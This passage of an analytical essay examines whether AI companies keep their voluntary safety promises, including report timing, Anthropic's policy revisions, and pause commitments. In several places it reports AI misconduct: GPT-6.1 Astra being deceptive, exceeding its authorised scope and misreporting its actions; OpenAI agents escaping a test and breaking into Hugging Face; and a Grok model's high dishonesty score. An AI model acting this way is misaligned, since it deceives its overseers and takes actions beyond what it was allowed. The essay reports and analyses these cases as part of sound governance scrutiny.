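| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No separate report |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | At launch |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 17 November 2025 | At launch |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | At launch |
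| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | At launch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | At launch |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | At launch |

The cases in the first three rows differ, though together they looked alarming in the summer of 2025. In less than four months, three leading developers had released important models without a report. Google told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release and that a report would come when the model was generally available. General availability came in June, so the report was two months early by Google's definition of a launch, but three weeks late for people who had been using the model since March. Google's explanation did not withdraw the promise, but it made the due date depend on how the company labeled the release.

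OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate system card, its name for a safety report. This was a dispute about whether a commitment applied, and OpenAI had a case, because the 2023 commitments covered only models beyond the existing frontier and it already had stronger models on sale. A month later it published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page. But a report is meant to tell people about the risks of a model they are using, and many people can use a model that is not the company's strongest. If OpenAI applied the same reasoning to every cheaper or specialised model, most of its releases would go without a report.

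xAI's was the longer of the two delays and the plainest lapse, since Grok 4 was its new flagship.

All three companies published a report with their next flagship. This is evidence against their having given up the practice, and it makes each 2025 case look more like a lapse or a limited exception than the start of a habit. It does not show whether the exceptions for experimental and non-frontier models are growing. Checking that would require data on every preview and minor model, which a list of flagships leaves out.

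The reassuring results in the 2026 rows may show only that companies are obeying the law. Since 1 January, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report no later than the deployment of a new frontier model. Where the law applies, it is now harder to tell whether companies are keeping their voluntary promise, and what they publish beyond the legal minimum will be better evidence. The 2026 rows also cover only three releases from one month. The series still needs GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, and xAI's releases, since xAI had the longest delay.

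Dates also don't show what a report contained. Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long, and Google published a fuller one later in April. Each row should therefore also record which tests the company reported and whether it said what the results meant for the decision to release the model.

### Anthropic's shortfalls in 2024

The closest thing to an isolated breach in the public record is a set of lapses that Anthropic reported about itself in October 2024, when it published the second version of its policy and described how well it had followed the first. It had finished the evaluations mentioned earlier three days late. Staff had also been unsure how and where to record changes to the placeholder tests listed in the policy. In some tests, they had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance, such as having it reason step by step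 or taking the best of several answers.

The last item matters most for safety, because a model that underperforms in a test for dangerous abilities looks safer than it is. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk because its models were still far enough below the thresholds. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better way to track its own compliance.

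Anthropic acknowledged these shortfalls and disclosed them without being caught first, so they meet the first condition for an isolated breach. The other two conditions, that the breach does not recur and that the commitment stays in force, are less clear for the late tests, because the new policy lengthened the interval between evaluations and Anthropic could no longer miss the old deadline. The lapse in testing technique is clearer, because the policy still required Anthropic to find out what a model can really do, and outsiders can check later reports for the techniques that were missing in 2024.

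A record built on self-reported lapses is unfair to the companies that report them, because a developer that never reviews its own compliance will have none to report. An observer should therefore count a disclosed lapse as some evidence that the company still checks whether it is keeping its promise.

### Normalization of deviance

Exceptions can become standard practice without anyone deciding that they should. Diane Vaughan, in her work on the Challenger launch, called this process the normalization of deviance.

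Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. After several flights, engineers found that the gas had damaged the rings, and they documented this openly. But with each safe return, NASA became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail. NASA had once required proof that a flight was safe, but now the engineers had to prove that this one was unsafe, and they could not. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

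In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe because they had come to accept damage over many years. This process is hard to detect from a compliance record because the organisation completes its reviews and follows its procedures throughout.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are exposed to the same process. They identify four mechanisms in past disasters and look for a counterpart of each in AI:

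1. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof to those who urge caution. NASA was behind on its launch schedule. AI developers compete with one another, and their governments compete too.
2. False assurance from prior success means taking the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The shuttle kept returning. AI companies release a model that has passed its tests, nothing terrible happens, and they trust both the model and the tests more.
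3. Structural secrecy, described earlier, keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had long handled small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. In AI companies, safety researchers may not reach the people who decide on releases, and several have left complaining that products came first.
4. Independent oversight weakens as overseers come to rely on those they oversee. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the American aviation regulator. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and judge the results.

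Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy. They call each mechanism "observable" in AI development, but support this with other people's research and public events. They did not follow release decisions inside a company or show that its staff had come to accept a risk they once rejected. They describe conditions in which deviance could become normal, but an organisation can work under commercial pressure for years without lowering its standards.

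Barkett and colleagues picked disasters that investigators had documented exhaustively, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. The review makes the mechanisms more credible in general, but it doesn't show that any AI developer has drifted.

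Direct evidence would look like NASA's flight records. Suppose a company's staff delayed one model because of a test result, approved the next model with the same result after a special review, and approved the third without a review because the second had caused no trouble. Memos recording those three decisions would be enough to establish the pattern. Outsiders rarely see such memos, but they can sometimes make a rough version of the comparison from published safety reports, if the company reports the same test for successive models and explains what it did about the result.

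Barkett and colleagues also mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident supports their warning that passing tests is weak evidence of safety. But it isn't an example of normalization, which requires people to carry on as before after a warning, because OpenAI changed its plans.

### Models that companies held back

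By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both loosened their written promises about holding models back. OpenAI's framework had allowed it since April 2025 to lower its safeguards if a competitor did, and Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. Both companies still delayed models considerably, although the looser wording suggested they would not.

OpenAI slowed down first, with the training pause described earlier. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: the Hugging Face incident, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the same day that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. The written threshold evidently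 still had some influence, since OpenAI cited it when explaining a costly decision. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, so the slowdown did not keep the model off the market for long.

The decision about its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was narrower. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which had been planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it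 reported what it had done. The model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, wrote that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

The cancellation covered the release of one model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, along with the Sol and Luna models it had launched the week before. The blogger thezvi noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so customers waited perhaps a few weeks longer for an improved model. The timing also raises the suspicion that OpenAI wanted publicity, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. However, OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, which makes that motive seem less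 likely.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is easy to misread because it contained several measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) and StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quote passages of the essay in which the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The pause on releases has no stated length, although CyberScoop's headline suggests that a release is delayed by six weeks.

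| Measure | What it restricts | Reason given | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Classifiers that catch misuse are not yet good enough for more capable models | Until they improve |
| Internal limit | Full use of one frontier model inside Anthropic | More testing, monitoring and controls | Not stated |
| Pretraining delay | Training of the next model | Security of the weights and quality of alignment | At least six weeks, November to January |
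| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones | A first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better AI | 14 days per model, as an experiment |

None of these measures withdraws models that Anthropic already sells. Amodei said no incident had prompted the pretraining delay and that it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model of AI progress to estimate that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. The 14-day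 wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures depend on a highly uncertain model, but they needn't contradict Amodei's claim, because a company can lose customers during a delay that hardly slows the technology.

The pretraining delay is also hard to verify. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced this publicly would probably produce a whistleblower. The staff transfers are better evidence because they are harder to reverse quietly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more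 than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Outside evaluators such as METR now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, so they may be able to confirm some of this. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect the measures to cost much.

Both companies' decisions are evidence against a simple story of decline. Two leading developers still treat poor safety results or weak safeguards as reasons to hold a model back, even when their written policies leave them more room than before. The sacrifice was modest, though, and each company set its own standard. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. When a company holds back a model at its own discretion,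 it remains free to release the next one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic hopes to formalise its steps over time. It could start before the release pause ends by publishing the standard that its misuse classifiers have to meet and promising to apply it to later models. If Anthropic resumes releases and says only that the classifiers have improved, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it kept to the standard or lowered it.

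## The reasons companies give

When a company departs from a safety promise, it usually explains why, and the explanation is evidence of whether it still accepts the promise. A company, like a state, concedes that a report was due when it makes excuses for publishing it late, but not when it argues against publishing reports at all. The excuse is useful even if insincere, because critics can quote it when the next report is late.

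Explanations are easy to give, and lawyers or press officers write many of them. An explanation deserves more weight if the company offered it before anyone complained, or if it commits the company to something outsiders can check later.

### From admission to refusal

Companies accused of breaking a promise tend to give one of four replies, each of which concedes less than the one before:

1. "We fell short, and this is how we are fixing it."
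2. "The promise doesn't cover this case."
3. "We have learned better, so we changed the promise."
4. "No company should be bound by this alone."

The replies are ordered by how much of the promise each one leaves in place. The order is a poor guide to honesty, because a company that openly rejects a duty may be more candid than one that invents a reason why the duty doesn't apply.

Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own compliance is the clearest admission, but it also became a claim to have learned better, as happens when a company responds to most of its lapses by rewriting the rules. Anthropic listed four shortfalls. Three were the late tests, the confusion over placeholder tests and the missing testing techniques described earlier. The fourth was that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin that the policy required between a model and a danger threshold.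 Anthropic addressed the missing techniques by changing what its staff did, and the other three shortfalls by changing the policy. It lengthened the testing interval, clarified the wording on placeholder tests and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. It had an argument for each of these changes.

California law has also made admissions riskier. Since January 2026, large developers can be fined there for violating their own frameworks, so a public admission could become evidence against the company. Even a company whose attitude hasn't changed now has a reason to argue that its promise didn't apply. If companies admit fewer lapses and dispute more cases after that date, that is weaker evidence of weakening commitment than it would have been in 2025.

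### Agreeing on the rule and agreeing on the action

A dispute over a promise can be about both which norm applies and what anyone should do about it. Stimmer (2019), in *Norm Contestation in International Politics*, calls the first the frame (the justification a government offers) and the second the claim (the action it defends). Two governments can agree on both, only the frame, only the claim, or neither.

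| Outcome | Agree on the norm? | Agree on the action? | Example among states | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Yes | Yes | Other governments rejected the Bush administration's reading of the torture ban | After an argument about preview models, the company agrees that they need safety reports too |
| Recognition | Yes | No | Governments argued within the same UN rules over whether force against Iraq was lawful | The company accepts that new models need reports but insists that this one is a minor update |
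| Neglect | No | Yes | Governments accepted a no-fly zone over Libya without agreeing on the norm behind it | The company withholds a model, as critics asked, but says it is short of computing power |
| Impasse | No | No | Governments still disagree about both the principle and the outcome in Kosovo | The company releases a model and cites competition, while critics cite its promise and want the model withdrawn |

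Neglect is easy to miss because the model stays off the market, as the critics wanted. But the company has not acknowledged any duty, so nobody can cite the episode as a precedent when the next model is ready. The 2026 decisions to hold back models therefore set a stronger precedent where the company cited a published threshold, as OpenAI did in August, than where it cited only its own judgment.

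Recognition can preserve a norm while leaving its meaning unsettled for years. Stimmer quotes Jeremy Greenstock, the former British ambassador to the UN, who told an inquiry into the Iraq war that international law has no supreme court. In 2009, legal opinions still differed on whether the invasion had been lawful, and no one could settle the matter. Disputes over AI companies' frameworks also have no final authority to settle them.

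### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and published a safety report the same day. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity ability. The Midas Project, the non-profit that tracks edits to company policies, claimed that the release broke OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. Gallagher sets out the project's argument in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Under the framework, a "High" rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI says in the report's introduction that it is activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the required standard.

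OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the text and concluded that it was not ambiguous. This summary of OpenAI's defence comes from Gallagher, who wrote for the organisation that made the accusation. But the main facts come from OpenAI's own safety report, and the two sides differ mainly over what the framework required.

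In Stimmer's terms this is recognition, because OpenAI cited its framework, claimed to have followed it and never suggested that such safeguards were unnecessary in principle. On that ground alone, the case looks like a routine dispute over how to apply the framework, which usually doesn't weaken a commitment.

The content of OpenAI's answer is more troubling than its form, because OpenAI also says that it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If the safeguards apply only to models with an ability that nobody can reliably measure, OpenAI can always say it has not established that they apply. It would be sensible to require the safeguards until a good test exists. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, and the new wording will be better evidence than the original argument. Requiring misalignment safeguards for every model rated "High" in cybersecurity would close the gap.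 Adding the autonomy condition would make the disputed reading the rule, and observers should count that as a weakening of the published text, even if OpenAI calls it a clarification.

Gallagher describes two similar disputes. On 12 February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode. The new version scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations. The later statement, unlike the first, implies that people could reasonably expect new testing. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from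 the start.

xAI's case went further. One week after it adopted its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, in August 2025, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking came in at 49%, just within the limit, so the number may still have had some influence. xAI dropped the limit in June 2026 without explanation, so nobody outside can tell whether the earlier dispute had anything to do with it. But the sequence is worth watching for elsewhere: a company first exempts a model from a rule, and later drops the rule.

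### Pause commitments at four companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reworded their promises to hold back dangerous models, and each has at some point made its duties depend partly on what other developers do.

Under its trial framework of December 2023, OpenAI scored the risk that remained after safeguards. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. In April 2025 it replaced these limits with the promise, described earlier, of sufficient safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or take other steps, such as more precise tests. It never promised a pause as the only option. Meta's framework of February 2025 called for stopping development at "critical"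 risk and not releasing a model at "high" risk. Meta later relaxed the rule for "high".

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | What depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards (2023–2025) | A duty to delay in two scenarios only (2026) | Whether Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all its close rivals are careful |
| OpenAI | No release above "medium" remaining risk, no further development above "high" (2023) | Sufficient safeguards before release, and during development at the top level (2025) | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
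| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps (2024) | General release only after an internal body finds the safety case adequate (2025) | Google DeepMind's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | Stop development at "critical" risk, do not release at "high" (2025) | Deploy "high" models with mitigations (2026) | Version 1.1 covered only models that surpassed the best in existence |

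OpenAI attached conditions to its clause on rivals. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders can at least check whether it acknowledged the adjustment.

The clauses also have opposite defaults. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic's new duty to delay begins only if its rivals either behave well or fall behind. If nobody knows what the rivals are doing, OpenAI must still keep its safeguards but Anthropic has no duty to delay, so OpenAI's text is now stronger on this point.

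### What Anthropic removed and added in version 3.0

Anthropic's earlier promise was the plainest of the four. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company presented the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 2.2 already contained a clause about competitors, but the pause was still the rule.

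Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and splits that promise in two. One column of a table lists what the company plans to do regardless of what others do. Another lists its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's promises are firmest where it already knows how to keep them, and they fall further short of its recommendations for the whole industry as the danger grows. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises to maintain its existing protections and expects to meet the industry standard too. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even users backed by the most powerful states could use or steal the model to cause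 a catastrophe. Its own plan at that level consists of ambitious security research, full records of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, better internal red-teaming, and published reports. It adds that it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

What remains of the pause is in an appendix on competitors, which describes three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
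- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic will match or exceed their level of risk reduction and delay as long as it needs to.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard** that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

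These conditions don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic wrote the revision for. A "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, which for now means compressing two years of AI progress into one. A model that could help design a new pathogen but fell short of that threshold would not trigger either duty to delay. And since Anthropic needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, it can usually go ahead when it is uncertain about them.

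The additions mostly concern disclosure and review. Besides publishing the roadmap of public goals and the regular Risk Reports described earlier, Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and withholds important information. It must also acknowledge in its reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks that other companies' models already create. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, and it must discuss in the report the competing models and what it has done to press for regulation. These requirements make a decision to proceed more visible and harder to take, but they don't forbid it.

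### The reasons Anthropic published

Anthropic explained the change by reviewing what it had expected of the policy in 2023. Some of those expectations had come true. The policy had pushed Anthropic's staff to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, the protections at the level it called ASL-3 had proved affordable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic gave three reasons why the rest of the plan had failed.

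The first was that Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped that a crossing would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

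Politics was another obstacle, as governments had moved slowly and federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels in ways that were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

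The policy itself rests on a more general argument about collective action. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's spokespeople gave shorter versions of this argument. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to Business Insider. Gallagher quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". These versions sound more like a commercial complaint that any company could make at any time, whereas the longer argument requires Anthropic to show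 that the world is safer if it continues.

According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, also wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A positive test result could have seriously harmed the company, so its staff had a motive to find a negative one. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure, but his argument applies to every pause commitment in which the company does its own testing. Another possible remedy is to keep the pause commitment and have outsiders do the tests.

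### Did Anthropic reject the duty or move it?

Version 3.0 can be called a validity dispute because it removes the core of the old commitment, which by Anthropic's own description had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic argued that a single developer should not be under such a duty; nobody was disputing whether a particular model had crossed a threshold. Any other developer can make the same argument, and if all of them do, each will be waiting for the rest. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

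On the opposing view, Anthropic kept the aim and changed who has to achieve it. It still holds that dangerous models need strong safeguards, publishes what these should be, and calls for third parties to judge whether developers have met them. Conditional duties are also normal, since people generally follow a norm when they expect others to. Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned, in earlier versions of the policy, that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. If so, the condition was there from the start and version 3.0 only made it explicit.

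The meaning of the old promise therefore depends partly on whether one goes by its written terms or by what people understood it to say. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company, though this is only one person's recollection. But a promise gets much of its force from what others reasonably rely on, and a clause that few readers noticed is a poor excuse for letting down people who relied on the rest.

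The text supports the first view of Anthropic's own commitment. Anthropic openly disputed the validity of a duty to pause alone, gave its reasons, and then withdrew the commitment. The opposing view has more support on whether Anthropic also damaged the wider norm that dangerous models need adequate safeguards. In Stimmer's terms, the dispute is one of recognition, because Anthropic and its critics agree that someone must contain the risk but disagree about what Anthropic must do meanwhile. It would become an impasse if Anthropic began to justify going ahead by citing only competition.

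Later evidence could distinguish the two motives. If Anthropic wanted to move the duty, one would expect it to support laws that would bind Anthropic itself, accept joint limits when rivals offer them, and publish whether it thinks the conditions in its appendix have been met. If it mainly wanted to be rid of the duty, one would expect it to narrow the remaining conditions or find new reasons to refuse whenever rivals showed restraint.

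### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The three situations in the appendix are worded the same in version 3.4 as in version 3.0, but Anthropic changed some of the text around them.

Anthropic stated in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.4 (2026) says the company is willing to "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic used that freedom in November. These statements create no duty, though, since every company is free to stop work on its own product. Version 3.2 did add a binding provision that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

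The changes to the thresholds are harder to classify. Version 3.0 set the upper biological and chemical threshold at models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than the COVID-19 pandemic. Since version 3.3, the model must be able to substitute for one of a few world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish. That requirement looks stricter, but the weapon now only has to be comparable to COVID-19 in its effects, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic says the new wording better reflects the threat it is worried about. This could well be true, but a reader can't tell from the text alone which change matters more.

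Version 3.4 made five changes. Anthropic clarified that steady progress does not meet its threshold for automated AI research, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It must now share completely unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of with all staff who have regular clearance. Reports may describe the company's activities as of a date up to thirty days before publication, and different outside reviewers may each read only part of a report. The fifth change is stricter, requiring Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from the public version.

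The research threshold matters most for the pause because Anthropic intends it to match the definition of "highly capable", on which both duties to delay depend. When the company narrows the threshold, it also narrows those duties without changing the appendix. Anthropic openly acknowledges that the threshold, which should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, narrowing it is the kind of change one would expect if the remaining commitment were shrinking, so it deserves a close comparison with the next version.

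The evidence that Anthropic meant to move the duty comes mainly from outside the policy. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In the sequel two months later, he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A company that only wanted fewer obligations would be unlikely to propose such a law, although a proposal commits the company to little until legislators take it up. Gallagher also points out that just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, a much less detailed document with no binding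 safeguards attached to its risk tiers. Anthropic kept its detailed promises voluntary when it could have made them legally enforceable.

Version 3.4 was still the current text when Anthropic revised its policy page on 2 December 2026, so the restraint it had just announced has not become part of the policy. Anthropic will soon have two opportunities to add it. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's October roadmap sets 15 January as the date for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that on 29 November OpenAI proposed that developers show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed levels of capability. The proposal does not specify who would check, but it is roughly what Anthropic said it was waiting for, so Anthropic's response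 will be a good test of whether competition was the real obstacle.

### Testing a claim to have learned

Anthropic presents version 3.0 as the product of two and a half years' experience, and companies describe most revisions in similar terms. Three questions help to check the claim. Does the company cite evidence it didn't have when it made the promise? Did it change the rule before the rule became a burden? Did it make any part of the rule stricter? Experience seldom shows only that promises were too demanding, so a company that draws only that lesson is probably learning selectively.

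Three of Anthropic's revisions give different answers.

| Change | New evidence | Timing | Anything stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval goes from three months to six (October 2024) | Yes: frequent tests had crowded out better ones | After a missed deadline | Yes: a new threshold for AI research and more internal review |
| Company no longer has to secure models against sophisticated insiders at ASL-3 (May 2025) | None cited, only an argument about likely threats | The month in which it first applied ASL-3 protections | No |
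| End of the unilateral pause (February 2026) | Some | Before a pause was due, but as thresholds were getting close | Yes, on disclosure and outside review |

Anthropic's reason for the insider change is the weakest. The company argued that biological misuse was more likely to come from many people getting round a model's filters than from an employee stealing the model. That is plausible, but Anthropic could have made the same argument a year earlier, and it made it just as the stricter standard was about to apply.

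Anthropic's most convincing reason for ending the pause is the evidence on measurement, because it could only learn by testing that its tests gave unclear answers. The slow response of governments was also new information, since Anthropic had expected them to act as the dangers became clear. The RAND report was not new information, because RAND published it in May 2024, and that October Anthropic issued a new version of its policy that expressly kept the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Competition wasn't new in 2026 either, though how much Anthropic would lose by pausing had changed.

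Timing is the hardest of the three to interpret. A company that rewrites a rule well before it applies isn't escaping an immediate penalty, and Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. But dropping a pause commitment early is also the easiest way to avoid ever breaking it, and the revision wasn't especially early. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required a written argument about misalignment rather than a pause, and Anthropic had already begun to publish such arguments. But the thresholds above it were closer than when the company last renewed its promise.

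Version 3.0 has several stricter rules, but they concern what Anthropic must disclose and who must review it. Anthropic did not tighten any rules on holding back a model. In Zhu's count, the commitments that became weaker far outnumbered those that became stronger. The fairest comparison is between changes on the same subject, because a company can tighten the parts of a policy that are easy to follow while loosening the one that is hard to follow.

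Anthropic could also have responded to unclear tests with a stricter rule. If staff can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, they can treat it as though it had, as Anthropic did when it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Extending that practice to the higher levels would have meant pausing in doubtful cases. Anthropic's findings about measurement are compatible with either policy, and it chose between them based on the argument about competitors.

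## How others respond and whether the change spreads

Anthropic justified the end of its unilateral pause by pointing to its rivals. Those rivals, and anyone else who might object, also affect whether the shared expectation survives. People who condemn a company for dropping a promise show that they still hold the expectation behind it. If hardly anyone objects, people may no longer hold that expectation. If other companies drop the same promise, one company's retreat has become a change in the norm.

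Silence from rivals or anyone else is hard to interpret. People may agree with the company or fear it, or they may have missed the change because the company announced it vaguely or not at all. If the company didn't announce the change, silence isn't evidence of what anyone expects.

### Whose reaction counts

A norm about holding back dangerous models applies to the companies that build them. Most people who comment on the norm do not have to follow it, so they risk little by criticizing, and their criticism is weak evidence of what developers think they are obliged to do.

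| Group | Does the norm bind them? | What their criticism can show | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Yes | That other companies still accept the duty, if they also keep it | Commercial advantage |
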